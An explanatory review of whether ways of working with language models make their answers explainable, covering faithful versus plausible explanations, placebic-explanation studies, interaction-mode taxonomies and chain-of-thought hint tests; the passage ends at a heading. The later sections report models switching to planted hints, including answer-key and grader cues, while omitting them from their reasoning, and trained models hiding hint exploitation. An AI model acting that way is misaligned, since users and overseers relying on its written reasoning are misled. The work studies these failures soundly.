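# Ways of working with language models, and whether they make a model's answers more explainable

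## What would it take for a language model's answer to be explained?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a special character. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt. People may type a prompt and read the reply, or use an interface around the model that might show the reply as a diagram or let them edit parts of it. They may also give the job to an agent, which is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as using a web search tool, instead of only replying. An interaction mode is any recurring pattern in how a person and a model exchange information to do a task.

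Some ways of working with a language model are appealing partly because they seem to show the user why the model answered as it did. Much of that appeal rests on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A user can ask for one. Developers also train reasoning models, which write a chain, often a long one, without being asked. The full chain is called a reasoning trace. Users of commercial products seldom see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary.

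A chain of thought reads like an explanation. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares the text to what a tutor might say to a student. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treat chain of thought as an interpretability technique, meaning a way to find out how a model works. The paper argues that a chain of thought is not enough for that purpose without further verification.

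Caution is needed because a model also computes things it never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" straight away, but the researchers found internal activity that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had taken an intermediate step that did not appear in its output.

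A model therefore reaches an answer through a particular computation, which a written explanation may or may not describe accurately. This is hard to check, because the tracing method gave its inventors satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. For most answers, nobody has an independent record of the computation to check the explanation against.

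### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that predates chain-of-thought prompting. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between a convincing explanation and a faithful one with a system in which one component makes a decision and a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with it. The second component has learned to write what a person would accept, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the first component did. The text is a post-hoc explanation, one written after the answer is fixed. They worry that a judge who reads a prediction that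 a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it, may be worse off than a judge who reads no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, whatever they are called. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and a critic can always find some input on which it does not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs.

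A third word, "verifiable", is needed for an answer or explanation that a person can check for correctness, however it came about. Verifiability depends on the person and on the time and tools available. Calling something verifiable makes no claim about the model.

A small problem shows how the three can differ. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate its designs. A bathroom floor has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question is its area in square feet. Six inches is half a foot, so the floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet and its area is 50 square feet. If a model writes those steps and answers 50, anyone who knows that a foot has twelve inches can check the steps and the answer in a few seconds.

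Now suppose that the prompt also contained a stray note reading "answer: 50", and that the model copied the number from the note and wrote steps to fit it. The reader sees the same text. The steps are still correct and verifiable, but they are unfaithful, because the answer came from the note rather than the arithmetic. If the note had read 60, the model would have answered 60 and written steps to fit that instead. Models do behave roughly this way. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints favouring a particular option to multiple-choice questions, and found that models may switch to the hinted option and write a chain of thought that justifies it without mentioning the hint.

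Suppose next that there is no note, and that the model gets the conversion wrong. It multiplies 60 inches by 120 inches to get 7,200 square inches, then divides by 12 and answers 600 square feet. It should have divided by 144, the number of square inches in a square foot. If the model writes down exactly the steps it took, its explanation is faithful even though its answer is twelve times too large. The explanation is still useful because a reader who knows the conversion can find the error, though a reader who vaguely remembers dividing inches by 12 may well find it convincing.

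In the last variation, the model answers 50 and explains that the area of the floor is the magnitude of the cross product of its edge vectors, (5, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). This is true, but someone who hasn't learned about cross products couldn't tell it from an explanation that got the operation wrong. An engineer could check it at a glance. Neither could tell from reading it whether the model had used vectors to reach its answer.

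With a bathroom floor, the layperson can ignore the explanation and work out the area herself, but she can't do this with harder questions. To study this situation, Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from India's JEE-Advanced engineering entrance exam. They reasoned that such people know enough science to follow an explanation but too little to confirm the answer.

Faithfulness hardly matters to someone who only needs the area of one floor and has confirmed that it is 50 square feet. It matters if she plans to rely on the same model for a hundred other floors without checking them, because then she needs to know whether it multiplies or copies. It also matters wherever the source of an answer is in dispute, as in the courtroom.

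### Four things a study can measure

The terms are not standardised. Jacovi and Goldberg list labels others had used for faithfulness or something close to it, including accountability, trustworthiness, fidelity and transparency. A claim that an interface makes a model "more transparent" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the researchers measured. Broadly, they have measured four things: whether users feel informed, whether users can find errors, whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, and whether the written reasoning discloses or causes the answer.

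Feeling informed is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to ask. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI, DeepSeek R1, reached its answer. One group read R1's own reasoning traces, and 56.5 percent of their responses rated the trace as helpful. The figure was 83.0 percent for another group, who read post-hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3, whose task was to argue that R1's answer was correct. R1's traces may not be faithful either, but R1 wrote them while working toward its answer. V3 had no part in producing the answer, yet people found its explanations the most helpful for understanding where the answer came from.

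Researchers measure error-finding by planting a mistake at a known place and seeing whether people locate it. Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error, including unit conversion, and asked participants whether a solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Because this tests performance, flattering prose cannot inflate the score the way it can inflate a rating. The test measures only verifiability, because the researchers chose the mistakes and the text participants read could not be evidence of why any model had made them.

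Discrimination is the ability to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Finding errors isn't enough to show it, because someone who distrusts everything will reject every wrong answer. Each participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw nine faulty solutions and one sound one, so a person who marked all ten as incorrect would have scored 90 percent on the correct-or-incorrect judgement without distinguishing between them. Asking for the faulty step partly guards against this. Palod and colleagues gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones, so a person who accepted or rejected all eight would have scored 50 percent.

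Researchers can study a model without users to find out whether its reasoning discloses what influenced its answer and whether the reasoning causes the answer. In a hint test, they plant a cue in the prompt and check whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it. In an intervention test, they alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that the two kinds of test often disagree, so they are not interchangeable measures of faithfulness. Many of the chains of thought that failed a hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness, such as one that replaces the chain with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changes.

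The tile problem shows how that can happen. Suppose the note reading "50" makes the model more likely to convert the inches properly, and the conversion then produces the 50. The written steps caused the answer, but they omit the note. Zaman and Srivastava would call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account in words must compress a computation spread across the whole network. That seems right, but a user who asked whether the note had any influence still can't find out from the written steps.

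Success on one of the four measures does not imply success on another. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this for discrimination with a hypothetical system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered most to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, yet every highlight is false as a claim about what influenced the model. Better decisions show that an explanation's plausibility tracks the model's accuracy, which can happen for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

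A faithful explanation can also fail to be useful. "I copied 50 from the note" would be faithful, but it would not help the reader know whether the floor measures 50 square feet. Even two measures of usefulness can give different results. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared real decision tasks with a common substitute, in which people try to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Results on the substitute did not predict results on the real tasks.

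### Explanations with nothing in them

If people sometimes respond to the form of an explanation and pay little attention to its content, then ratings of explanations have a more serious problem than loose vocabulary. The idea goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies", which has the grammar of a reason but adds no information, since anyone using a copier has to make copies. The psychologists called this "placebic" information. The equivalent for the bathroom floor would be "50 square feet, because that is the area the tiles cover".

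When the favour was small, 60 percent of people agreed when given no reason, 93 percent when given the empty ("placebic") reason and 94 percent when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person, 24 percent agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when little is at stake, and start to consider the content of a reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

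The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the two sizes of favour and got compliance of 37.5 percent with no reason, 50 percent with an empty reason and 62.5 percent with a real one. The gain from the empty reason is 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, had already run a partial replication at copying machines and failed to reproduce the result. In her studies the content of the reason made a difference, and people were less willing to help someone who did not want to wait than someone who felt sick.

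Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. They built a mock nutrition app and asked 30 people to use it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group of ten saw no explanations, another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real ones, which described the calculation and gave the system's certainty. Trust ratings were similar for placebic and real explanations, and higher than with no explanations on nearly every question. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four of the ten did in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a difference of four to none would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, and the researchers rightly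 only described their results.

A larger experiment had more mixed results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits, then tested them without help. During practice, one group read placebic explanations, which only restated that the best age was best. A second group read actionable explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A third group read no explanations. On the test, the actionable group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the group with no explanations by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05, so the placebic explanations did not improve people's choices. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them.

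That is good evidence that people's satisfaction with an explanation does not always depend on its content. It is weaker evidence that the form of an explanation alone makes people more satisfied, because the placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group that read nothing.

In other studies, people noticed when an explanation was poor. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. For *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues wrote plausible but unfaithful "bogus explanations" for an AI that predicted whether songs would win the Eurovision Song Contest. People who read them were less likely to follow the AI. Empty or false explanations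 can evidently win trust in some settings, but nobody has yet established which ones.

Language models make the question more pressing because they can easily produce fluent reasons for any answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes the word "exoplanation" for model-written text that only looks like an explanation. It classes the use of such text where people expect a real explanation as a dark pattern, a design that works by misleading the user. Eiband and colleagues had earlier concluded that a study comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of having any text at all, so it needs another group that reads a placebic explanation.

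*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in its tests of model-written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. The explanations improved the readers' accuracy on none of five tasks but raised their confidence. The control showed that the rise came from the presence of text, whatever it contained. In one task, however, confidence rose too little to distinguish from chance when the explanation was added to the data it described.

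## How have the ways people work with language models been classified?

Most classifications of how people work with language models come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Researchers mostly developed these classifications to help designers choose a form of interaction for a task or notice a combination nobody had tried. They recorded what users and models exchange, and had little reason to record whether the exchange reveals how the model reached its answer.

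### Four modes from 73 papers

Gao, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Taxonomy for Human-LLM Interaction Modes* to look beyond the chat window, which ChatGPT had made the default. They searched the 2021 to 2023 proceedings of four conferences: CHI (human-computer interaction in general), UIST (interface software), CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work) and IUI (intelligent interfaces). Using terms such as "prompting", "GPT" and "human-AI", they found 164 papers. Two of the researchers assessed these independently, then met to decide which to keep. They kept 73, including 34 from CHI.

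For each kind of interaction, the researchers noted who takes part, what the person wants and what the model becomes able to do, when in the work it happens, and how. They divided the work into four phases. Suppose a doctoral student is using a model to draft a literature review. In the planning phase, before any exchange with the model, she decides what the review should achieve and how to get there. In the facilitating phase, the model helps as she works, for instance by completing a paragraph that she then accepts or rejects. By the iterating phase, she has a sequence of prompts that works, and she improves it by adjusting the prompts or the outputs, without further conversation. In the testing phase, she varies her prompts to see how much the results differ.

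Gao and colleagues then sorted the papers into four modes. Standard prompting is the ordinary exchange of text. The user interface mode adds forms, buttons or diagrams. The context-based mode gives the model rules, examples or a role to play. In the agent facilitator mode, a model supports work among people, for example by guiding their discussion or assigning tasks. The four modes are divided into eleven submodes, and an appendix lists the papers under each.

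| Mode | Submode | What it involves | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 1.1 Conversation | The user types and the model replies in text | 12 |
| | 1.2 Conversation with reasoning | The model works through smaller steps, each building on the last | 2 |
| User interface | 2.1 Structured prompt input | The user fills in separate fields for the parts of a prompt | 9 |
| | 2.2 Varying output | The user controls the format of the result | 14 |
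| | 2.3 Iteration | The user marks errors and regenerates parts | 8 |
| | 2.4 Testing | The user tries out variants of a prompt | 3 |
| | 2.5 Reasoning | The user edits or rearranges the steps of the reasoning | 6 |
| Context-based | 3.1 Explicit context | The user supplies rules or categories to apply | 4 |
| | 3.2 Implicit context | The model infers what to do from examples or a role | 6 |
| Agent facilitator | 4.1 Team process | The model helps people communicate or decide | 4 |
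| | 4.2 Task delegation | The model assigns tasks according to ability | 4 |

The number of papers on each mode is a poor measure of how common it is in practice, because interface conferences publish papers about interfaces whether or not many people use them. Plain conversation has 12 papers and varying output has 14, but far more people chat with a model than use a research prototype that formats its output.

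Two of the categories involve reasoning. In the first, conversation with reasoning, the model breaks a task into steps and uses the result of each in the next, as in a chain of thought. In the second, an interface for reasoning, the user can handle those steps directly, for example by moving blocks around on the screen or changing an intermediate result before the model continues. Gao and colleagues note that reasoning in their field mostly involves an interface, which is why the text-only category has just two papers.

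Structured prompt input is easily confused with structured prompting, which means giving instructions that fix the form of the model's reasoning, such as numbered steps or a schema to fill in. PromptMaker, a typical example of structured prompt input, has separate places for a prefix, settings and examples. It organises what the user types but doesn't constrain how the model reasons. Structured prompting has no submode of its own, and the closest one is conversation with reasoning.

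Gao and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and acknowledge that some categories overlap. The overlap is especially awkward for categories involving reasoning. AI Chains is a system that lets users split a task into a series of model calls and edit what passes between them. The paper's appendix lists it under conversation with reasoning, but the body gives it as an example of an interface for reasoning. The paper also uses VISAR, a visual tool for planning argumentative essays, as an example of both interfaces for testing and interfaces for reasoning.

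### What "agent facilitator" meant

Gao and colleagues added the agent facilitator to their taxonomy after the first draft. That draft, preserved in the appendix, had no category for teams and mostly described categories as a language model plus an interface, reasoning, a role or context. The agent facilitator differs in kind from the other categories because it is defined by the model's position among people rather than by anything a designer has attached to the model.

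Some of the systems in this category were not language models, because the researchers kept a few studies of other AI agents that they considered relevant. Their examples of team support include a 2021 agent that asked for clarification in conversations between native and non-native speakers, and chatbots from 2022 that helped people reach consensus on a design. In task delegation, the system divides work among people and machines according to what each is good at.

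So "agent" here meant something close to "go-between", which only partly overlaps with the usual current sense of a model that acts over several steps. A model that spends an hour searching databases for one student is an agent in the current sense, but it doesn't help people work together. A chatbot that summarises a committee's views does, even if it takes no action except writing the summary. Gao and colleagues' collection included a system of the first kind, AutoSurveyGPT, which automatically scans the abstracts of papers and extracts keywords. They classified it under explicit context because it follows rules that the user sets in advance.

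The term has not become standard. Later schemes tend to classify systems by the number of people and agents involved, or by how much freedom the agent has, and neither shows whether the agent stands between people. There may also be few such systems to classify. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 studies of people using language models to develop ideas and found far fewer tools for groups than for individuals.

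### Systems that combine modes

A system can have features from several modes. Gao and colleagues encourage designers to combine modes, for instance by giving a model worked examples and adding an interface for entering prompts. The combinations they list were not tried in any of the papers they reviewed.

If a system can belong to several modes, overlaps between the categories are less of a problem, because AI Chains can count as both a form of reasoning and a form of interface. But one mode is then not enough to describe such a system, and anyone who reports that "an interface" improved people's judgement would have to say what else the system contained.

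Other researchers have adopted the questions more readily than the modes. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?*, a 2025 survey of simulations populated by AI characters, borrowed the questions who, what, when and how, and added why. It applied them to each interactive method within a system, and found seven such methods in Generative Agents, a well-known simulated town whose characters run on a language model. A product can therefore involve many ways of working at once, and a user may move between them within minutes.

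### Control, autonomy and intent

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, surveyed systems in which people give an agent information, feedback or control while working with it. They describe each system by five components: its setting and participants, the feedback people give, the type of interaction, the order and timing of the work, and how messages travel.

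The most useful part of one classification divides collaboration between people and agents into four types. In delegation, a person gives instructions at the start and the agent carries them out, as when an investor states how much risk to take. In supervision, the person watches and intervenes, as when a remote operator monitors the movements that a model plans for a robot. In cooperation, people and agents pool their efforts toward a shared goal. In coordination, they fit interdependent tasks together so that they don't get in each other's way.

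The distinction between delegation and supervision matters for explanation because a supervisor needs something to inspect while the work is going on. But the label describes only the person's role, so someone who sees only a progress bar still counts as a supervisor, even though they will catch few problems.

Zou and colleagues also sort feedback by type, by level of detail and by when people give it. They give AI Chains as an example of corrective feedback, in which the user directly fixes what the system has done. Gao and colleagues had classified the same system by its reasoning steps, and both descriptions are accurate.

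Autonomy is one of two dimensions in *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review by a team at the University of Split. The team drew on searches in July 2024 and January 2026. Because these returned thousands of records, the team took the 100 most cited, the 100 most recent and the 100 most relevant from each search, removed duplicates and ended up with 87 studies.

The first dimension is the mechanism of interaction. A user might explore a question in conversation, ask for help with a defined task, use the model through the tools and controls of a larger application, or set a goal for an agentic workflow, in which the system plans and carries out several steps. The second dimension is how much the system may do on its own. An advisory system only makes suggestions. Under guided execution, the system follows a constrained process and asks the user to confirm important steps. Under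 delegated execution, it can run code or operate other software without approval for each action. High-autonomy systems coordinate several agents over long sequences of actions with little human intervention.

Because the team keeps the dimensions separate, it can classify a system as complicated without classifying it as independent. PromptChainer, a visual editor in which users connect prompts into a chain and inspect the output of each one, counts as tool-mediated interaction with guided execution. AutoGen, a framework in which several specialised agents exchange messages and may run code, counts as an agentic workflow with high autonomy. Both divide a task into parts, but in PromptChainer the user decides what the parts are.

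The Split team also offer a formula for the prompt itself:

P(x) = I(x) ∘ C(x) ∘ D(x) ∘ O(x)

Here x is what the user provides, and ∘ means that one piece of text follows another. I is the instruction, C the context, D the data and O the output specification. For the doctoral student, I might be "draft a literature review", C the subject of her thesis, D a set of abstracts, and O a limit of 800 words plus a request to explain how the model grouped the papers.

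The team list "reasoning transparency" under O, alongside style and length. That is the right place for it, because the student can require the reply to contain an account of the grouping just as she can require it to contain 800 words. She can check the word count, but no requirement on the output can guarantee that the account is faithful.

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, argue that most earlier reviews, including the one by Gao and colleagues, sort systems by the interaction and neglect what the user wants. They examined 198 papers on systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. Their scheme has six facets. Grain is the level of the request, from a distant goal to a specific mouse movement. Gap is the detail the user has left open. Explicitness is how directly the user expresses the request, provenance is who shaped it, temporal scope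 is how long the system keeps acting on it, and commitment is whether the user has firmly decided or only has a preference.

The most useful facet is gap. Suppose the student asks for a review of research on sleep and memory and does not mention animal studies. She may not care whether the review includes them, she may have a firm view that she forgot to state, or she may have no view until she sees two versions side by side. The system could ask "Should I include animal studies?" in every case, but the question helps her recall an answer if she forgot to state her view and invent one if she has no view yet. Ram and colleagues repeatedly found that similar-looking mechanisms addressed different problems.

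They also found that when a person and a system shape a request together, systems seldom record who contributed what. Over time, users may mistake a system's suggestion for their own idea. If the student's review has no animal studies because she accepted a suggestion and forgot, a record would help her work that out, but it wouldn't show how the model wrote the paragraphs.

Some researchers prefer a continuous range to separate categories. In *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm*, Colazzo (2026) describes a range that starts with interfaces where the user only converses. Further along, interfaces have more graphical elements and more direct manipulation, which means acting on objects on the screen instead of describing what to do. She suggests that specialised work may benefit from direct manipulation, while beginners and people exploring a subject may do better with a chat. The idea is still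 more of a proposal than a classification, because the paper is a plan for doctoral research and its first question is how to model the range.

Colazzo cites a study of decision support in which a conversational interface produced more trust and satisfaction than a graphical one. If that result carries over to language models, it is a reason for caution, because more trust is an improvement only when people have better grounds for it, and an interface's place on the range does not show whether they do.

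Research on creative work uses other criteria. *A Taxonomy of Human--MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation* (2026) distinguishes four modes by who holds creative responsibility, though it cautions that real collaboration is more continuous than these categories suggest. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) examines how people and AI share agency and how people keep control. *A Map of Exploring Human Interaction patterns with LLM* (2024) arranges 110 papers by collaboration and creativity, and Li and colleagues sort theirs by stage of work, from defining the scope of a problem to selecting among ideas.

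### One literature review under three schemes

The student could get her literature review in at least three ways. She could ask a chatbot for a draft and its reasons for grouping the papers as it did. She could use a visual editor to set up separate steps for sorting the abstracts, summarising each group and writing the text, and check the output of each step. Or she could give an agent the topic and some rules for choosing papers, and come back when it has found and read the papers and written the review. The table applies three of the schemes to these options.

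| What the student does | Gao and colleagues | *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* | Ram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot for a draft with reasons | Conversation with reasoning | Task-oriented assistance, advisory | Distant goal, details left open, request shaped jointly |
| Builds and checks the steps in an editor | Interface for reasoning | Tool-mediated interaction, guided execution | Concrete operations, request shaped mainly by the user |
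| Hands the job to an agent | Explicit context | Agentic workflow, delegated execution | Distant goal, details left open, request shaped jointly |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the agent. The Split team places it far from the chatbot on both dimensions because it acts in several steps without asking. Ram and colleagues' scheme can put it in the same position as the chatbot, because the student wants the same thing from both, leaves the same details open, and lets the system settle them. The 2024 taxonomy groups it with AutoSurveyGPT, among systems that follow explicit rules. If the student gave the agent a topic but no rules, it would have no obvious place in that taxonomy, since the agent facilitator mode is for teams.

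They also disagree about which options are similar. Gao and colleagues treat the interface for reasoning as an extension of conversation with reasoning, which makes the chatbot and the editor closely related. Ram and colleagues would separate them, because the student decides how to do the work when she uses the editor but only what result she wants when she uses the chatbot.

These schemes can all be valid because they serve different purposes. A company deciding when an agent must ask permission needs to know about autonomy. A designer whose users keep getting drafts they didn't want would learn more from the facets of intent. But it is a mistake to apply evidence about one group to another just because they share a name. For example, a finding about "agents" in the 2024 sense, such as the chatbots that helped people agree on a design, is not evidence about an agent that reads papers overnight.

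Many real products would also fit more than one row. A chatbot that searches the web before it drafts is partly a conversation and partly a tool-using workflow. The Split team's rule is to classify a system by whatever dominates the user's work, and to report any secondary mechanism that gives the system more autonomy or bypasses the user's confirmation. This rule is sensible, but two people could easily disagree about what dominates.

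### How far to rely on the labels

It is mostly unknown whether independent researchers would assign the same labels. Gao and colleagues had two people annotate papers and discuss their differences, but did not report how often the two agreed. One person did all the coding for the sketching taxonomy. In the Split review, a second reviewer checked 60 of the 572 records screened by abstract and agreed with the first on which studies to include in 88.3 percent of cases. The kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. For that review's example systems, the lead author assigned the labels and the co-authors reviewed them.

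Ram and colleagues were more careful. Two of them independently coded 50 of the 198 papers, discussed the definitions, and coded the same papers again before dividing up the rest. They still coded only the assumptions about users built into a system's design, because they could not tell from a published description what any actual user had in mind.

Two of the classifications are too old to include the agents that people now leave to work for hours. The papers behind the 2024 taxonomy stop in 2023, and those behind the map of collaboration and creativity stop before July of that year. The Split team covers studies up to the end of 2025 and expects some systems to change category as models gain memory, planning and tools. Ram and colleagues searched up to August 2026 but left out systems that only help people understand or analyse something, which would rule out a tool built solely for checking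 a model's reasoning.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out how an answer was produced. It is not a dimension of any scheme in the table, nor is it one of the five components of Zou and colleagues. The Split team come closest, treating it as one of four principles for evaluating a system after classifying it. The other three are control, error handling and support for learning, and the team state that these principles are not a further dimension of the taxonomy. By transparency they mean cues that make a system's behaviour understandable, such as its goals, intermediate steps and sources.

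Keeping transparency separate seems right, because systems with the same classification can differ greatly in how transparent they are. Suppose one agent returns only the finished literature review, and another also returns every search it ran and every paper it rejected. The student can check much more of the second agent's work, yet both are agentic workflows with delegated execution. The team suggest that high autonomy generally makes a system more opaque. This is plausible, since several agents may exchange messages out of sight while the user sees a single chat window, but a general tendency is a poor guide to how opaque a particular system is.

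The team's definition also has a gap, because a system that clearly displays its goals and intermediate steps counts as transparent even when those steps did not produce the answer.

Gao and colleagues' category of interfaces for reasoning includes tools that differ in what they show about how an answer was produced. It includes PromptChainer, in which the output of one prompt becomes the input of the next, and Graphologue, which turns a model's responses into interactive diagrams. In PromptChainer, the user can see text that the next step receives. A diagram of a response may make the response much easier to follow, but it adds no evidence about what led the model to write it.

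Even two interfaces that look identical can differ in this way. Suppose a form has boxes for the width, length and area of the bathroom floor from earlier, which measures 5 feet by 10 feet. In one version, the model fills in all three boxes. If a stray note in the prompt gives the area as 60 square feet, the model may copy 60 into the last box, or adjust the other boxes to match. In the other version, the model fills in only the width and length, and an ordinary program multiplies them. The area now has to come from the two numbers on the screen, although the note could still have influenced those numbers. A user who sees only the completed form cannot tell which version she has, and any scheme that classifies interfaces by what the user sees and does would give both versions the same label.

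## When a model writes out its reasons, does it disclose what moved its answer?

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it to reason in writing before it answers, or to use a reasoning model and read its trace. Medical researchers are more likely than most to treat this text as showing how the model works internally. *CoT Is Not Explainability* found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers using chain of thought did so.

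A reader can check the steps a model writes out but can't normally tell whether something is missing. The hint test avoids this problem because the researchers plant the influence themselves, like the stray note in the problem about the bathroom floor.

### How the hint test works

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model sticks with A, or moves to B or D, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, they conclude that the professor's opinion influenced it, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. This gives a disclosure rate:

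disclosure rate = switched cases in which the model mentions the hint ÷ all switched cases

The hint usually points to a wrong option, because a switch to the correct one might only mean that the model solved the problem on its second attempt. A model can also pick the hinted option by chance, so some researchers measure how often it picks that option without a hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted biasing features in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for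 exploiting hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from the standard collections MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. With the other five, models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times.

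The models disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they disclosed the hint 56.3 and 81.0 percent of the time, respectively.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure for nominally the same model, so these figures should not be read as progress since 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that the new test counted more kinds of statements as disclosure.

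### Who decides what counts as a mention

Because there are too many traces to read by hand, researchers search them for keywords or ask another language model to judge them. The choice of method has a large effect on the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search alone found disclosure in 74.4 percent. When a panel of three models also voted on the traces that the keywords had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every trace, found disclosure in 69.7 percent, the figure given above.

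The table compares the second and third methods for each hint.

| What the hint tells the model | Switched cases | Disclosed, by keywords plus panel | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's metadata give this option | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
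| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. In 883 cases the keyword search and panel found disclosure and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Suppose a trace begins "the professor thinks C, but let me work it out", goes through shaky chemistry and arrives at C. It passes the keyword search but may well fail Claude's stricter test, because it presents the answer as the model's own work.

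I would not call either standard the right one for every purpose. ​

A mention of the professor's opinion is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the prompt contained one. A reader who wants to know why the model chose C needs the stricter standard, because the switch to C is evidence that the opinion mattered, even though the trace presents the answer as independent work. But the stricter standard also requires judges to guess from the text whether the answer depended on the opinion, and they will guess differently.

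The choice of judging method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models, at 98.9 percent, when judged by keywords plus a panel, but seventh, at 68.3 percent, when judged by Claude. Rates from studies with different judges are not comparable, and a single faithfulness figure means little without the method used to measure it.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

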